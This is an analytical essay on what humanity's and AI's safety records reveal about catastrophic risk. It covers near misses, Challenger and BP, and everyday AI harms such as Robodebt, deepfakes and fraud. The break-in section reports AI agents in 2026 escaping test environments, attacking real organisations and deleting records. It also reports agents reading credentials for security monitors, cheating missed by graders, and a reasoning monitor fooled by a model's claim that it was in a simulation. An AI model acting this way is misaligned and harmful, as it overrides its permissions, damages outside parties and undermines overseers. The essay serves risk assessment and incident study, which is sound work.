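If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is good evidence about natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to estimate the highest plausible combined risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and all other natural causes, including unknown ones. If the extinction rate is μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. With a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, so the true risk is probably below that too. Counting the roughly two million years of the genus *Homo* lowers the 1 in 87,000 figure to 1 in 870,000.

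Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked how selection effects, if real, would change their limits on the extinction rate. Suppose humans could study their past only after some lucky development, such as language. In a very dangerous world, the few species that survived to study their past would mostly be those that developed language early, so they would find a short history behind them. A long history would therefore still be evidence of safety, and in the simplest model the limits at most roughly double. The evidence would disappear only if the development had to take almost exactly as long as it did. They find this implausible, partly because signs of modern human behaviour appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The extinction rates of other mammals also fit their limits. Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary,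 but his limits are practically the same as theirs.

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI, which our ancestors never faced. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit. In 200,000 years without extinction, humans have been exposed to nuclear weapons only since 1945, and hardly at all to capable AI. The method that gave a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural causes gives a limit of 44% a year when applied to four years of chatbots.

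The dispute over the anthropic shadow therefore makes very little difference for extinction by AI. Four years of survival are very slight evidence for an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1% if Thomas is right, and no evidence if he is wrong.

The anthropic shadow is irrelevant to smaller AI disasters. A pathogen designed with AI that killed a hundred thousand people, or even a billion, would leave many survivors to record it. In Ćirković and colleagues' formula, Q would then be 1 and the underestimate would vanish. A pessimist therefore cannot explain the absence of such disasters by saying that nobody would be here to notice them. He has to argue that AI could not yet cause one, that people prevented it, or that four years without one were likely anyway.

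## What near misses and small failures show

A year without a catastrophe can still contain *near misses*, which are events that could have become much worse but did not. Calling an event a near miss is therefore a claim about what else could have happened. If two airliners pass 30 metres apart in cloud and neither crew knows the other is there, a small change in course could have killed everyone on board. The danger may be much smaller when two display pilots pass at the same distance in a manoeuvre they have practised for months.

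People can draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss. Suppose a lorry's brakes fail on a mountain road and a crash barrier stops the lorry at the edge. A pessimist will point out that the brakes failed above a cliff, while an optimist will point out that the barrier held.

Which side has the better case depends partly on how much of the driver's escape was luck. If barriers line only half the road, a lorry without brakes has about an even chance of going over the edge, and this escape is little evidence that the road is safe. If they line 99% of it, the road is well defended. Even then, one success is weak evidence that barriers usually hold, although the same event proves that brakes can fail. After one success, the formula for clean records puts the upper limit on the barriers' chance of failure at 95%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a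 row.

It also matters whether the defences are independent. Suppose the brakes fail on one journey in 1,000, and the barrier fails to stop one runaway lorry in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a lorry goes over the edge on one journey in a million. But overloading makes a lorry more likely both to burn out its brakes and to smash through the barrier. If a tenth of brake failures come from overloading so severe that the barrier fails too, a lorry goes over about once in 10,000 journeys, a hundred times as often.

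### Twenty-four safe shuttle flights

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The shuttle fleet had flown 24 times before, and every crew had come home.

Engineers had known for years that gas could erode the seals or leak past them, because they had seen both after several earlier flights. But the shuttles kept returning, and NASA and the company that built the boosters came to treat some damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the "normalization of deviance".

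The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, attacked this reasoning in an appendix to the commission's report. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Because tests showed that a ring would fail only if the cut were a full radius deep, officials said there was a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it's still standing. The designers had not meant the rings to erode, so the erosion was a sign that they did not understand what was happening. He compared relying on earlier flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

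The 24 flights were also too few to show much. According to Feynman, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 flights would return safely, so the safe returns were only weak evidence for the managers' figure. By the time the fleet retired in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one loss per 68 missions.

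The damaged seals were much more informative than the safe returns, but only when compared with the undamaged ones. The commission found damage on all four flights with a joint temperature below 18°C, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. Challenger took off at about 2°C, far colder than any launch before it. NASA and the booster company discussed the cold the night before, but they compared only flights that had damage. Some of those flights had been warm, so the link between cold and damage was hard to see.

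### Why people find near misses reassuring

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making, tested how people judge such events in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft who, short of time, had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. His decisions were the same in every version, but there were three endings:

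- the mission succeeded without any trouble;
- the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could still send its data because of where the sun happened to be;
- the flaw caused a problem, and because of where the sun happened to be, the spacecraft was lost.

The near miss and the failure differed only in the position of the sun, but participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free success, and lower after the failure.

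In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a severe storm, with a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure, or to stop and wait. Those who also learned that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. This was a mistake, because they already knew the risk and the earlier escapes did not change it. With a 40% chance of failure in each storm, about one rover in five would get through three storms by luck.

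The experiments show that people can find an escape reassuring even when it contains no information about the risk. They do not show that people should ignore their escapes. Outside the laboratory, we aren't told the true probability, so surviving a storm is some evidence that storms are less dangerous than we thought.

The details of a near miss can reverse this effect. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin asked people how they would prepare for a hurricane. Those who read that earlier storms had left their home unharmed took fewer precautions. People became more cautious when the description added that a tree had fallen on a neighbour's car, though their own home was again unharmed. So an account of an AI break-in that stresses which data the agent did not reach may leave readers less worried than an equally accurate one that stresses how far it got.

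### Small accidents and large ones

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew these ratios as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that a workplace with few small accidents was unlikely to have a large one.

Two disasters in the oil industry show what is wrong with that conclusion. In 2004, BP's refinery at Texas City had the lowest injury rate in its history. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions.

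On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. Managers from BP and from Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that made anyone miss a day of work. Transocean later described 2010 as its best year for safety because its overall injury rate was so low.

Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strained backs. Handrails, gloves and training prevent many of these, but they don't prevent an overfilled tower or a badly sealed well. Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind happening to the same person, but people who borrowed his triangle often left out that condition.

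Both companies had useful warnings, but not in their injury figures. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the unit that exploded at Texas City had previously had eight serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack, and that managers had done little to investigate them. Four months before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, gas had surged up a well beneath another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, in very similar circumstances. That crew shut the well in time, but Transocean did not properly pass the lesson on to the crew in the Gulf.

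A record of small failures is evidence only about larger failures with the same causes. To judge whether AI agents will stay inside a test environment, we need to look at agents that had a chance to leave one.

### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from four leading developers got into real organisations' computer systems without permission. Most of the known cases happened during tests of the models' hacking skills.

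The most serious incident OpenAI has found took place in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

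The known damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and made some of it public, but OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alert came three days later. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training to improve its safeguards.

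A month earlier, on 19 June, another internal OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending, a task unrelated to hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

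OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs and had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but it did not notify the Australian agency that runs the portal until 10 September. It sent the notice to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. OpenAI later said that its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

Some security experts doubt that this was a hack. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived copies of the site show it let visitors in without a login. If so, the case reflects the website's bad configuration as much as the agent's behavior. But according to OpenAI's notice to the Australian government, the model also wrote to the server, which goes beyond reading open pages.

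Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, all from cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a configuration error. Anthropic describes what happened:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then reached a security company's database;
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records;
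- an internal research model got into unrelated organisations' accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real;
- an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Some of these events were more than near misses, because deleting a company's records is a real harm, if a small one. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs. It didn't find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

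In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were biased in how they read the evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no aims beyond the exercise.

The configuration error does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

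Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a security test by an outside firm, and Meta has said that its models hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing. Less is publicly known about these cases than about OpenAI's and Anthropic's. They matter mainly because they make it harder to blame the hacking on one company's training methods or one careless testing team.

### How much was luck?

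Developers can roughly estimate how often an AI model would fail by repeatedly restarting it partway through an incident and seeing what it does next, whereas nobody could launch Challenger a hundred times to see how often its seals would fail.

Anthropic reran the case of the research model that had stopped when it realised its target was real. In most of the reruns, the model carried on attacking, so the company concluded that the original decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome". Anyone who had cited that decision as proof of the model's good character would have made the same mistake as Dillon and Tinsley's participants.

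The reruns were more encouraging for Opus 4.7, which was much less likely to go ahead when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 kept going when it had clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% may overstate what they would do in the real world.

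### How independent were the defences?

When OpenAI's isolated environment failed, much of what might have served as a second defence was missing. The company had built monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The agents also lacked the instructions and controls that OpenAI gives its public products. In later tests, these cut the rate of such behaviour more than a hundredfold.

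The agents could also have weakened the remaining defences, because the secrets they read in OpenAI's systems included credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. Monitoring offers less protection if an intruder can also get the credentials to switch it off.

Anthropic found another shared weakness when it tested whether its monitors would have caught its own incidents. One type, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. The same faulty reasoning could therefore lead a model to act and keep the monitor from flagging the action. However, Anthropic says that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour, and that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked the three main incidents.

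Hugging Face's response is probably the best evidence for optimism, because the company caught and contained the intrusion itself, using defences that did not depend on OpenAI's. But it did so only after the agents had taken control of a server, and a smaller organisation might not have noticed the intrusion. The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident from OpenAI, nearly three months after it happened.

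### Warnings that people had already seen

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed some of them using the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to suspicious activity by agents, but they decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal company service. Engineers repaired it, and the tests resumed. The people handling the outage did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

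People saw signs of this failure beforehand and carried on, as they did with the seal damage before Challenger. But NASA argued about the seals for years, whereas OpenAI had a few weeks and its knowledge was scattered across teams.

A small failure that developers overlook in AI training can also make a later one more likely, whereas damage to one of the shuttle's seals did not weaken the next. If a model cheats on a task and the system that scores its work misses the cheating, training can make the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that it had rewarded some behaviour of this kind before the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case in which a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission, and the AI system grading its work did not consistently flag this as a problem.

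Outsiders may also not hear about small failures, which are easier to hide than a catastrophe and can go unreported for months. OpenAI invited researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident, but it set the terms, and according to Fortune (2026) the review covered only about a week of events. Fortune also reports an episode on a German wiki that OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose.

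### A week of outages

The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies affected by a series of computer failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The failures followed a summer of break-ins, which had made it tempting to see AI behind every computer failure.

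Coincidences like this are more common than they seem. Suppose 40 large outages happen each year, independently and at random times. In any given year, there is about a 20% chance that at least five fall within a seven-day period, so we should expect such a week roughly once every five years.

AI contributed indirectly to at least one of the failures. Organisations were rushing to repair security flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such repairs. This is evidence that rushed repairs can break things, but not that AI agents are escaping from tests more often or would do more damage if they did. Adding the outages to a list of AI near misses would repeat BP's mistake in reverse, by treating failures with different causes as warnings of the same disaster.

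The break-ins also need sorting. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the companies were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, including failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke the models. Most had caused no known harm outside the companies. We can learn little from such a total until someone separates the cases in which an agent reached another organisation's systems from those in which it only tried.

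### How much the break-ins should change an estimate

To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned AI would have to take a harmful action that nobody asked for, get past the limits its developers set, and avoid being stopped in time. It would also need the ability to kill many people, and would have to use it.

The events of 2026 are mainly evidence about the first three steps. Suppose that in 2025 a sceptic gave each of these steps a 20% chance of happening with some future model, and treated them as independent. He would have put the chance of all three at 0.8%. If he raises each figure to 60% because of the break-ins, the chance of all three becomes 22%, about 27 times as high. Someone who had already put each step at 90% would have much less reason to change her mind.

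The sceptic may still think catastrophe is unlikely. If he thinks that mass deaths would follow in only one case in 100, his overall estimate rises from 0.008% to about 0.2%. The break-ins are little evidence about the one-in-100 figure, because the agents were trying to get test answers and statistics, and none of them came close to killing anyone. Everything that happened is compatible with METR's view that the models' limited capabilities keep the risk low.

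The break-ins also give some support to the optimist's argument that smaller accidents will come before huge ones. They caused only modest damage, and companies responded with pauses, new monitors and wider searches of old test runs. But the models involved had reduced safeguards, so how often they misbehaved is a poor guide to what the public versions would do. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. That may not hold for other companies' models, since the agent in the Medicare case had only a research task.

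According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, while other executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour. Further incidents should help to settle this. There will be good evidence that the new defences work if developers' own monitors stop agents dozens of times, across different models, before they reach anyone else's systems. But if outside organisations keep finding the agents first, the absence of serious harm will be due more to the goals the agents happened to have than to the defences.

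## What everyday AI harms add up to

Almost nobody disputes step 5 of the argument from a clean record, that AI already harms people in ordinary use. It is far less clear how much harm it does. Anyone who wants to rank present harms above a possible catastrophe needs some idea of how large those harms are, and the figures people quote most often are counts of reported incidents.

### Counting incidents

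The AI Incident Database is a public archive of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor, which counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database recorded in all of 2025.

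The gap comes from how the two lists are made. Human editors compile the database from news stories, court filings and other public documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event, an actual or narrowly avoided harm, and an AI system without which the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way. Editors record what the sources allege without judging whether it is true.

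The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models identify the AI incidents among the events reported, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles. If a newspaper covers an event more than four days late, the software will probably record it as a new one.

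Both lists depend on what journalists cover, and the database also depends on what its editors look for. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, at least 15 of them from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that he noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

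The number of incidents can also rise while AI becomes safer to use. Suppose people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024. A 55% rise in incidents would then mean 22% fewer incidents for the same amount of use. Neither list records how much people used AI, so neither is enough to calculate an incident rate.

A count also doesn't measure severity. One of the 148 incidents is a system that skipped and misread graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona. Another is a US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Iranian officials reported more than 100 deaths. AI's role is so far only alleged, but if investigators established that the strike would not have happened without AI, the record would no longer be free of AI-caused events above a threshold of 50 deaths.

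The counts probably also miss many harms. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to under-represent harms inside private organisations or during ordinary administration. Outsiders can find fake videos much more easily, and image, voice and video generators now account for about half of the database's entries, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which classifies them. The database also leaves out statistical findings that cannot be traced to particular events. If researchers showed that bad medical advice from chatbots had caused 10,000 extra deaths, but could not identify which ones, the number of incidents would not change.

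### Robodebt

Some of the best figures on harm from automated decisions come from Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government began in 2015 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) describes the scheme's central error, which was one of simple arithmetic. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied income figures for longer periods. The scheme averaged that income over the fortnights without checking when the person had earned it.

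Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She would therefore seem to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and she could receive a debt notice even though she had reported everything correctly.

The same mistake affected people with irregular work all over the country. A Senate inquiry's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

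Spread over almost five years, 433,000 people is more than 200 a day. No single day stood out, and to each person the debt could look like a private dispute with a government office. The total was a little over US$1 billion, which is the threshold in California's SB 53, but no single incident came close to that amount.

Some of the harm cannot be expressed in dollars. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that some victims killed themselves. Under the class action settlement, people close to someone who died can make a claim if a debt materially contributed to the death. The government admitted no liability, however, and the settlement does not establish how many such deaths there were.

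Compensating the victims has taken far longer than the scheme lasted. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that victims received about A$112 million in 2022, on top of refunds, and that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. With about 125,000 registered claimants, the new money averages about A$3,800 each before the litigation funder's commission. The administrators expect to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

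Robodebt was not AI by most current definitions. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* distinguishes systems that apply fixed rules from machine learning systems, which find patterns in data. Robodebt applied fixed rules. The royal commission that investigated it called the system "extremely rigid" (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*) because it would keep applying its coded rules until a person changed them. Only two of the commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). Many of the others concern legal advice, the treatment of vulnerable people and the conduct of public servants.

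### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud or made them repay far more than they owed, mostly between 2005 and 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, a total of at least €1.2 billion.

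Here too a small error could lead to a very large demand, because the authority took an all-or-nothing view of the law. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid her own €500 contribution, the authority could demand all €10,000 back.

Machine learning did play a part this time. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

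But officials used the model only to select whom to check. People decided that a minor error should cost a family its entire benefit, and many victims came under suspicion for other reasons, such as using a childcare agency that investigators suspected. With a fairer repayment rule, the model would have singled out the same parents but done far less damage.

The scandal also shows how hard it can be to trace the later effects of such a decision. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had taken more than 2,000 children from affected families into care, and many people blamed the debts. But when the agency compared these families with similar ones, it found no evidence that the scandal had made child-protection measures more likely.

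Together the two cases are strong evidence that an automated system can harm hundreds of thousands of people by repeating one mistake. They are weaker evidence about AI, and calling both simply AI disasters overstates the machines' role. But AI lets governments automate decisions that nobody could write fixed rules for, which gives them more opportunities to repeat such mistakes.

Repetition can also make errors easier to correct. Some witnesses told the Australian parliament's inquiry that bias in an AI system is easier to find and fix than bias in people. The claim has some merit, because when a thousand officials each misjudge claims in their own way, repealing a single rule won't correct them all. But somebody has to be willing to look for the errors, and the Robodebt scheme continued for almost five years despite repeated complaints.

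### Chatbots, suicide and delusions

The most serious allegations against today's general-purpose systems are in lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy, but the settlement does not establish what caused his death.

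Atherton's list of incidents includes further claims that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions before a suicide attempt, a homicide and a campaign of stalking. Some of the published transcripts are disturbing, but a transcript cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been in distress anyway, and the figures do not show whether the conversations helped or harmed them.

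Some evidence shows how a chatbot could make matters worse. Stanford HAI describes a test in which models answered 368 prompts of the kind people send to AI companions. The models encouraged attachment more often than they kept a suitable distance. For instance, they agreed when they should not have or drew the user away from other people. In a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people, published in 2025, those who used a chatbot more ended up lonelier. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may equally have led them to use it more.

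A plausible mechanism and several troubling cases are good reasons for a company to change its product, but they are not enough to estimate how many deaths chatbots cause, or even to say whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

### Sexual deepfakes

AI's role is much clearer with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, because the fake itself is the harm and an AI system made it. In the largest known episode, which began in late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly.

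The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The estimate for children implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, so chance alone could make that estimate about 20% too high or too low.

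How the group defined these images matters more than how it sampled them. It counted realistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones, and it did not know which subjects had consented or whether the original photographs were already revealing. The number of people harmed is therefore unknown, though clearly large. X restricted the feature in January, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

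Surveys can count victims directly. In February 2026, UNICEF reported that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their image into a sexual deepfake in the past year. This figure is extrapolated from survey answers, and some children may not know that such an image exists or may not want to say so. Even half that number would be more than a thousand times the number of incidents of all kinds in the AI Incident Database for 2025.

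### Fraud

Some frauds clearly depended on AI. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which deepfakes impersonated his colleagues. Smaller cases are now routine. Atherton lists a $13,000 extortion in Washington that used an imitation of a daughter's voice, and a cryptocurrency scam that used a fake video of Canada's prime minister and cost an elderly person in Ontario nearly $1 million.

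No one knows how much AI adds to the total. Americans told the FBI they lost $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, a third more than the year before. AI's share would be about $830 million if it was responsible for 5% of those losses, and about $3.3 billion if it was responsible for 20%. Victims usually cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote a well-written scam email, so even careful reporting would not show which figure is closer.

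A small 2024 experiment suggests how AI might increase fraud. Researchers divided 101 volunteers into several groups and sent them phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking on a link. AI-written emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic spam. The AI did the work at a tiny fraction of the experts' cost. If criminals respond by sending personalized messages to people who would once have received only spam, losses should rise. The experiment did not test whether criminals do this, or how many of those who clicked would also have handed over money.

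### Jobs

Governments and payroll companies measure employment well, so the dispute over jobs is almost entirely about causes. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to study employment after the release of ChatGPT. They found that in the occupations where AI could do most of the work, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less affected occupations. The comparison accounts for problems at particular firms, but rising interest rates and a slump in technology hiring also affected some of these occupations at about the same time.

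Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1% up to 2024. Hiring of beginners could still have fallen, since such a fall could be missed in an average over all workers.

American employers blamed AI for about 55,000 (4.5%) of the 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The count relies on employers' stated reasons, and a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. These figures are a poor guide to present losses because none of them covers the much more capable AI agents of late 2026.

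### Small risks and a billion users

More than a billion people use AI. For illustration, suppose that using a chatbot gave each of a billion people a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying from its effects. The expected number of deaths would be

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,000 a year.

Nobody has measured such a rate, and the true one could be far lower, zero, or even negative if chatbots save more people than they harm. But even at the rate in the example, people would hardly notice the deaths. Ten thousand deaths a year is about 27 a day across the world. A city of a million users would have ten a year, among thousands of deaths from other causes.

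Testing before release would probably miss a risk of this size too. If the chatbot's effects killed 1 in 100,000 users a year, a company that followed 10,000 users for a year would have a 90% chance of seeing no such deaths. By the rule of three, it would need to follow about 300,000 people for a year without one such death to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. It would also have to recognise when the chatbot had caused a death.

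The total depends on the assumed rate. At 1 in 10 million, it would be 100 deaths a year, and at 1 in 10,000, it would be 100,000. Rates that sound small can produce almost any total, so the calculation is a reason to measure the rate but can't replace measuring it.

### Three objections to a grand total

One objection is that an honest account must include benefits, which incident databases leave out by design. Atherton lists a Waymo car that drove onto a flooded road in Texas and was swept into a waterway, and another that reportedly obstructed an ambulance. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars have also had roughly 800 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. In medicine, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women found that breast screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Some of these women will probably live longer because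 their cancer was found earlier, though earlier detection does not always save a life.

This objection defeats any argument from gross harm that AI does more harm than good. It has less force when the question is which harms to prevent. If a company can stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide without making cancer screening worse, the benefits of screening do not justify letting the chatbot continue to do so.

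Some of the harm would also have happened without AI. The world's suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year, so among a billion chatbot users we should expect roughly 90,000 suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people will have talked to a chatbot shortly before they died. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, they would cause 900 extra deaths a year, and if they lowered it by 1%, they would prevent 900. National suicide rates often change by more than that from year to year, so we could not tell the two cases apart from mortality statistics alone.

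The database's own test does not remove this problem. A scam with an imitated voice counts as an AI incident because it would not have happened in the same way without AI. But the criminal might have taken the same money with an ordinary phone call, in which case AI added nothing to the total loss.

The third difficulty is that different kinds of harm have no common unit. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately rated the severity of ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but the reviewers had the same instructions and reports.

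The total also depends heavily on the exchange rate between harms. If 1,000 false debts are as bad as one death, Robodebt's 433,000 debts are equivalent to 433 deaths, but at 100,000 debts per death they are equivalent to about four. People can reasonably disagree by that much, so a single total for all AI harm would mostly reflect someone's choice of weights. It makes more sense to total each kind of harm separately and to state the weights used in any comparison.

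### Where the data are good

| Harm | What is measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless car crashes | Crashes and miles driven | Enough miles to compare deaths |
| Wrongful automated debts | People affected and money, after official inquiries | Schemes that nobody has investigated |
| Sexual deepfakes | Samples of images, surveys of victims | A reliable number of victims |
| Job losses | Employment by age and occupation | Agreement on how much AI caused |
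| Fraud | Total reported losses | AI's share |
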